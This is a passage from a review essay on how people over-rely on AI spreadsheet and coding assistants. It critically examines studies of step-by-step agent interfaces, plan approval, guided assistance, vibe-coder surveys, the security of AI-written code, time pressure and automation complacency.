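PISTA users completed an average of only 0.15 more of the five parts, which is negligible compared with the variation between participants. They found about three more issues per eight sessions. Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test for either result, and the issue count includes some that PISTA itself flagged. PISTA users also wrote shorter prompts, because they could correct one step without restating the whole request.

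The clearest difference was in how people described the agent's work (p = 0.015). After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and researchers counted each mention of a step, a reason, a formula, an agent error, or a particular cell or column. PISTA users gave fuller accounts, while users of the ordinary agent mostly talked about errors.

Fuller accounts are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who says that the agent divided the hours by the number of missions in column C mentions a formula and a column but misunderstands the calculation. PISTA users had also just read descriptions of the steps and could repeat them, much as people using Ivie could recognize labels they had seen. A better test of comprehension would ask what happens to Acaba's average if he goes on another Soyuz flight. The right answer is that it becomes his new total hours, because the formula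 still counts only one mission.

Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches and ten used the explanations, but only six used the feature that displays formulas and data ranges. Sabouri and colleagues say seeing the formulas made checking manageable, which may be true for those six.

### Was the extra trust calibrated?

Participants said they trusted PISTA more than the ordinary agent because they could inspect each step. One said, "I wasn't worried about the changes it's making." Another "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, and considered this an important benefit for real use.

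Sabouri and colleagues argue that working through the steps creates the conditions for calibrated trust. But they also write that people trusted PISTA's output more because they had watched it develop, "not because it was more accurate". Since the results were about equally good with both agents, the extra trust does not seem calibrated.

The study does not show whether people trusted the correct steps. They might have accepted correct steps with more confidence and checked doubtful ones more carefully, but the overall increase in trust would not reveal this. The researchers would need to record how often people accepted correct and incorrect steps. The share of parts completed can't replace these rates, because some participants may have run out of time on a part without accepting a wrong answer.

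Seeing each step could lead users to check the finished workbooks less thoroughly, which could cancel out the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors across many workbooks, and users who check only the finished workbooks catch 50. With a tool like PISTA, they catch 40 while the agent is working. If they then check the finished workbooks as carefully as before, they catch half of the other 60, leaving 30. But if they feel they have already checked everything and catch only 10 more, 50 errors remain, the same number as without the tool.

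Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the workbook they had made with PISTA. Ownership may motivate people to check their work, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. Panko's students built their spreadsheets by themselves and still greatly underestimated their chance of having made an error.

### Agreeing on a plan first

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft tested a less demanding kind of involvement, in which the user approves a plan before the agent edits anything. In their Plan Mode, the agent asks clarifying questions, then writes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users can edit the plan directly, ask the agent to change it, or have the agent carry out only the first few steps. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Copilot in Excel.

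The study had 24 participants who used spreadsheets at least weekly and knew how to use formulas. Each did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half made a personal budget and a schedule, while the other half used large data tables to choose a holiday and a film.

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions and generally preferred Plan Mode. But only ten of the 24 made any change to the first plan, and only two edited it directly. Six used the option to carry out part of the plan, but 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it valuable in itself. Having that control may make the tool more pleasant to use, but it can't correct a formula unless people use it.

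With Plan Mode, participants stated more of their requirements before the agent began and made fewer corrections afterwards (an average of 1.4 rounds, compared with 2.2 without it). Kumar and colleagues suggest that planning helped participants build spreadsheets closer to their goals. Participants' ratings don't support this, since 19 said the spreadsheet was what they had been aiming for with Plan Mode and 20 said so without it. The workbooks also had similar contents in both conditions. Tasks took longer with Plan Mode (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8).

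Kumar and colleagues did not score whether the workbooks were correct. Choosing a film has no right answer, although a budget can still contain a wrong sum. The study therefore shows what people liked and what they put in their workbooks, but not whether planning reduces over-reliance. The researchers raise the possibility of automation bias, because participants mostly answered the questions the agent asked and then accepted its plan.

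A plan can also be right even when the formula is wrong. The researchers told the agent to leave technical details out of the plan to keep it readable. For the astronauts, a suitable step would be "Add a column with each astronaut's average mission length." The journalist would have no reason to object, because the mistake is in how the formula counts missions. A clarifying question could prevent the mistake, but only if the agent detects that the way to count missions is unclear.

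People may also approve a plan that is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and users took part where necessary while the agent carried it out. But people easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. The tasks did not involve spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet user reading a short plan has the same difficulty, because there is no result yet to compare with the data.

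### Doing part of the work oneself

A tool can also leave most of the work to the user. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) compared two assistants they had built for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. AutoCopilot, based on GPT-4, tried to carry out each request completely. GuidedCopilot, based on GPT-4o, gave illustrated instructions and offered to automate only simple steps, such as sorting. Users could correct the details it had picked out of their request before it automated a step. In the astronaut example, GuidedCopilot might sort the table for the journalist and explain how to write the formula.

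Twenty people used both assistants in both programs. One spreadsheet task was to find the five best products and chart their sales by region.

| Google Sheets | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the task completed | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of the completed part | 12% | 82% |
| People who completed the task | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

These very large differences mostly reflect how badly AutoCopilot worked. It chose from a limited set of ready-made functions and could fail when a request needed several of them, and Khurana and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks with several stages. For example, when asked to colour quantities above 40 in one column, it might colour the whole sheet. Current spreadsheet agents would handle such tasks far better.

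AutoCopilot's mistakes were also easy to see. Across both programs, participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot and 89 with GuidedCopilot. About three quarters of the AutoCopilot attempts involved undoing its mistakes. The experiment shows that people need instructions and control when automation fails visibly. It provides little evidence on whether doing more of the work themselves helps people notice a plausible but wrong number from an agent that usually succeeds.

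Participants also felt they learned more with GuidedCopilot, and half of them applied what they had learned about Figma to a later task. But six of the 20, mostly male computer science professionals, preferred AutoCopilot because they thought it saved time.

### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight of agents requires "active participation in decisions as they are made" rather than better ways to review finished work. They say that PISTA users caught errors they would have missed in a later review, and some participants described such errors. But users of the ordinary agent, who reviewed finished work, found nearly as many issues and completed nearly as much of the task correctly.

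SQLucid produced the strongest result for accuracy, although its users saw the steps only after the model had written and run the whole query. They accepted far fewer wrong answers than people using the other tools. ColDeco also explains finished calculations, but its helper columns produced no clear improvement. The timing of a review may therefore matter less than whether users can easily reach the faulty step and fix it.

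Users who take part can correct errors earlier, which is an advantage even if they don't notice more of them. Suppose the agent uses the astronauts' averages to rank them, draw a chart and write a summary. If the journalist corrects the count before these steps, they start from the right numbers. Otherwise, someone has to find and redo everything that depended on the mistake. An agent can redo the steps quickly, but the journalist still has to check them again.

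But each pause takes time. If an agent stops 20 times and the user spends 30 seconds on each step, approval takes ten minutes. On the cost-benefit account, users will start approving steps without checking them once most turn out to be fine. The PISTA participants used it for only one short task, which was too brief to show whether this would happen. Sabouri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which interfaces designed to make people think reduced over-reliance. People preferred less demanding interfaces even though they did worse with them, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which kind of involvement works.

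A direct test would give all participants the same agent and the same explanation of each step, but half would see the explanations during the work and half at the end. Some steps would contain planted errors. Researchers could then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong steps, how long they spent, and how carefully they checked the finished workbook. Checking the workbook matters because some errors are easier to see in the result than in any single step. A journalist who had approved every step might still notice that Acaba's average mission length in the sheet equals his total time in space.

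## How expertise, time pressure and tool reliability change reliance

People over-rely on the same assistant to different degrees, depending on their expertise, how much time they have, and how reliable the tool has seemed. An accountant may test a generated formula carefully on a quiet afternoon but accept a similar one at a glance ten minutes before a meeting. After a year without noticing a mistake, the accountant may stop checking the formulas altogether.

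### What vibe coders do when something goes wrong

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI tool and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were non-developers with no formal training or professional experience in programming, a third novices and a third professionals. The non-developers resemble end-user programmers. About half of them used AI for small scripts or automation, and almost a third for data analysis. ChatGPT was the most common tool in all three groups.

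The groups had similar views of the risks but differed in how they responded to errors. The table gives the median answer to five of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
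| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. In a separate question, about 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a "perception–action gap", in which people at every experience level know that the code may be faulty, but those with less experience are less able to do anything about it.

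The gap is plausible, but the survey measures only what people say about themselves. Agreeing that AI code often hides problems is much easier than noticing a problem in a particular program. People in every group typically agreed both that they review code carefully and that they usually run it once to see if it works, so their reviews may be less careful than they say. In an earlier review of 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), the same team found that people often skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own work.

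The amount people programmed without AI predicted how often they checked better than their group did. With each step up a six-level scale of weekly programming without AI, the odds of checking more often rose by a factor of 1.15. The odds were therefore about twice as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom (1.15^5 ≈ 2), although the margin of error allows anything from almost no effect to nearly a fourfold one. Being a professional may still matter, because regular programming is much of what separates the groups. Almost half of the non-developers never programmed without AI, while about half of the professionals did so for 11 or more hours a week.

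### Why experienced people still miss errors

Experienced people often fail to catch mistakes, which is surprising if experience helps. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, about two thirds of the programmers who judged assertions were professionals, yet participants accepted half of the incorrect assertions. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed scientists and found essentially no correlation between years of programming and how many kinds of check they reported (r = −0.03).

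These results can fit with the vibe-coder survey because removing an error requires the user to look at the faulty part, recognize the error and then repair it. Suppose a professional and a beginner both look at half of the faulty formulas and recognize half of the errors in them, but the professional repairs 90% of the errors they recognize and the beginner only 30%. The professional then removes 22.5% of all errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) and the beginner 7.5%. The two would score the same in an experiment that tested only whether people recognize errors.

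Experiments on code also tend to leave out the people with the least experience. Everyone in Kaufman's experiment could read Python, and learning to read code at all may matter more than another ten years of practice. Relevant skill can still help among people who can read code, as it did for the students in Balepur's study who knew more about web programming.

General experience also isn't enough to know what a particular program should do. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 others at work. How well developers understood AI-written code depended on whether they had helped to write it or whether it followed their team's conventions, not on seniority. In the survey, those who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. But 99.1% of respondents had at some point accepted AI code that later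 turned out to contain a subtle bug. One such bug in a career is enough to count, so this figure shows that experience doesn't fully prevent these mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

It is hard to judge whether code is secure because insecure code can work perfectly in ordinary use. Suppose a program adds new students to a database by pasting whatever name the user types into a database command. Testing it with a few real names would not reveal a problem, but someone who types a command instead of a name could delete or steal records.

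In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
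| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | 21% | 14% |

People with Codex gave fewer secure answers than people without it on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. Those who trusted Codex most tended to do worst. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in Codex at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers, though only four people gave secure answers.

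The evidence that Codex made code less secure is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The clearest result was on encryption, where 52% of people with Codex wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of those without it (p = 0.017). But when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the effect of Codex fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the database task. The text says 7% of people without AI wrote code open to the attack described above, but the breakdown of answers lists 21% of their solutions as insecure. With the higher figure, the difference from the Codex group could easily be due to chance.

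Other experiments have not confirmed that assistants make code less secure. In an early study by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with a weaker version of Codex produced serious security bugs at most 10% more often than those without it. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure code on a harder problem and made no difference on an easier one.

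*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Each built part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Among those whose programs worked, the average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but they lean towards AI making code more secure. Developers with more programming experience scored higher, although experience explained only about 4% of the variation in scores (r = 0.2). Experience with security made no significant difference.

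*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people believed about their code. Forty-four professional developers each did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. On the harder task, 20 of 22 people produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody produced a fully secure program in either condition, although they all knew the researchers would assess security. Developers acknowledged that their solution was insecure only three times with Copilot and eight times without it, a difference that was not significant. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present without AI, as it was among Panko's spreadsheet builders.

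Copilot could often have helped if participants had asked. Only two deliberately raised security in their prompts. When the researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices", it corrected 13 of the 14 programs that used an outdated security protocol or didn't specify a version. Spreadsheet users may face the same difficulty. An assistant could easily make the Acme formula ignore stray spaces, but the owner would have to suspect there were some.

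Newer tools still often write code that works but is unsafe. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the working code that AI agents wrote contained vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

### Measuring reliance under time pressure

A deadline makes it harder to spare time for checking, since ten minutes spent on a formula just before a meeting could mean leaving the rest of a report unfinished. But the deadline does not make the formula more likely to be right or an error less harmful.

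To study such effects, researchers need to measure how much work people hand over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate this by comparing what someone did with what they would have had to do without AI. Their software records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screen, then groups these into steps. GPT-5.2 identifies the steps in which the person used AI and estimates which steps an average user would have needed to do the same work by hand. If n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without AI, then

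offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose an analyst builds a budget in ten steps and uses AI for two of them. By hand, those two would have taken five and three steps. The other eight stay the same, so the total by hand is m = 16 and the score is (16 − 10) / 16 = 0.375. The score counts every step equally, however long or difficult it is. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps as plausible.

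Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four.

| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| Steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| AI outputs reused with little or no change | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| AI outputs rejected | 15.6% | 22.8% |

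The average score was 46% higher with the shorter limit (p = 0.018). A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that each step with AI replaced about six manual steps in both groups, so the difference came mainly from how often people used AI.

The experiment was meant to test the score, not the effect of deadlines. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, from earlier research on tasks such as matching faces, that time pressure increases reliance, and took the higher score as a sign that their measure works, so the result can't independently confirm the assumption. The simpler count of steps that involved AI, which doesn't depend on GPT-5.2's estimates of manual work, also differed between the groups (p = 0.03).

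A high score also doesn't establish over-reliance, because it doesn't measure whether the output was wrong. People who had an hour reused more of the output unchanged, which gave them fewer chances to notice mistakes, but the researchers did not measure how many mistakes they accepted.

The researchers tested how well people understood their finished programs. Those with higher reliance scores understood slightly less, but the correlation (r = −0.145) could easily be chance in a group of 40. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out about 30% of participants, who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their programs, but leaving out people who don't fit a pattern will always make it look stronger. Several of those left out had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning with it back and forth. As in the experiments on learning, how people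 used the assistant may matter more than how much they used it.

Some people check less as the work continues, even without a fixed deadline. One scientist in O'Brien's survey admitted to reading the code less and running it more as a project grew longer and more complicated.

### Confidence in the tool and in oneself

In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used generative AI (a separate study from *Vibe Visualizing*). Respondents described real examples from their work and rated their confidence in the tool, in their own ability to do the task and in their ability to evaluate the result. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, people more confident in the tool reported less critical thinking about its output, while people more confident in themselves reported more. Respondents also said their effort had shifted from producing work themselves to checking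 the AI's output and fitting it into their own work.

These are correlations between people's own ratings, so they don't show that trusting the tool causes less thinking. People may be most confident in AI on easy tasks, which need little thought. The survey also didn't establish whether the output was right. Giving a correct email little thought is not over-reliance, and people who remember thinking hard may still have missed a mistake.

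O'Brien's team used the same three ratings with scientists who program. The scientists' confidence in the AI was about the same at every level of experience, but their confidence in their own ability rose with experience. Those with less than about four years of programming tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more tended to trust themselves more. If Lee's pattern held here, the beginners should have checked less, but they reported about as many kinds of check as everyone else. The study's count of checks doesn't show how thorough they were.

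Beginners can reasonably trust the tool more than themselves, since it may well write better code than they can, but it is hard for them to know when it is wrong. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, one developer trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

### When the assistant is usually right

Research on cockpits, control rooms and other automated workplaces suggests that people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. Psychologists call this automation complacency. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes reviews from 1997 and 2010 that found this pattern. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid.

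One explanation is that people have limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes the 2010 review as attributing both complacency and automation bias to how people divide it. Checking less can also be a sensible response to a lower chance of error. It becomes a problem when people check less than the remaining risk justifies, or keep checking less after moving to a harder task.

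Complacency can cancel out a small improvement in an assistant, but not a large one. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share of wrong outputs that users accept | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 93% | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 9 |

In the second row, the assistant is more accurate, but slightly more errors get through because users check less carefully. In the third, users are just as careless, but there are far fewer errors to miss. If users accept 60% of wrong outputs, switching to an assistant that makes more than 40% fewer errors will reduce the number of errors they accept, even if they stop checking.

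This holds only if people keep using the assistant for the same work. An average SpreadsheetBench 2 task changes 594 cells, so at the risk in the last row, a user would still accept about five wrong ones. People may also give a reliable assistant more important work, where each error does more harm.

It is unclear how strongly complacency affects people who use language models. None of the language-model experiments described so far tested whether people checked less when the assistant was right more often. In the vibe-coder survey, people who had been vibe coding for longer did not report checking any less often (odds ratio per step 1.01, margin of error 0.86 to 1.18). This is weak evidence, because they may not have noticed a gradual change in their own habits, and people who had been caught out by an error may have become more careful.

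If people do become complacent when errors are rare, experiments with weaker models probably overstate how likely people are to catch any given error. Participants who saw frequent errors had good reason to stay alert, whereas people who use a current assistant for short formulas may go weeks without seeing a mistake.

Long periods without trouble also leave people less prepared to take over. According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), as automation becomes more robust, people tend to become less aware of what is happening and less likely to step in when needed. An owner whose agent has updated the monthly accounts for a year may notice a wrong total but no longer know the workbook well enough to find the cause.
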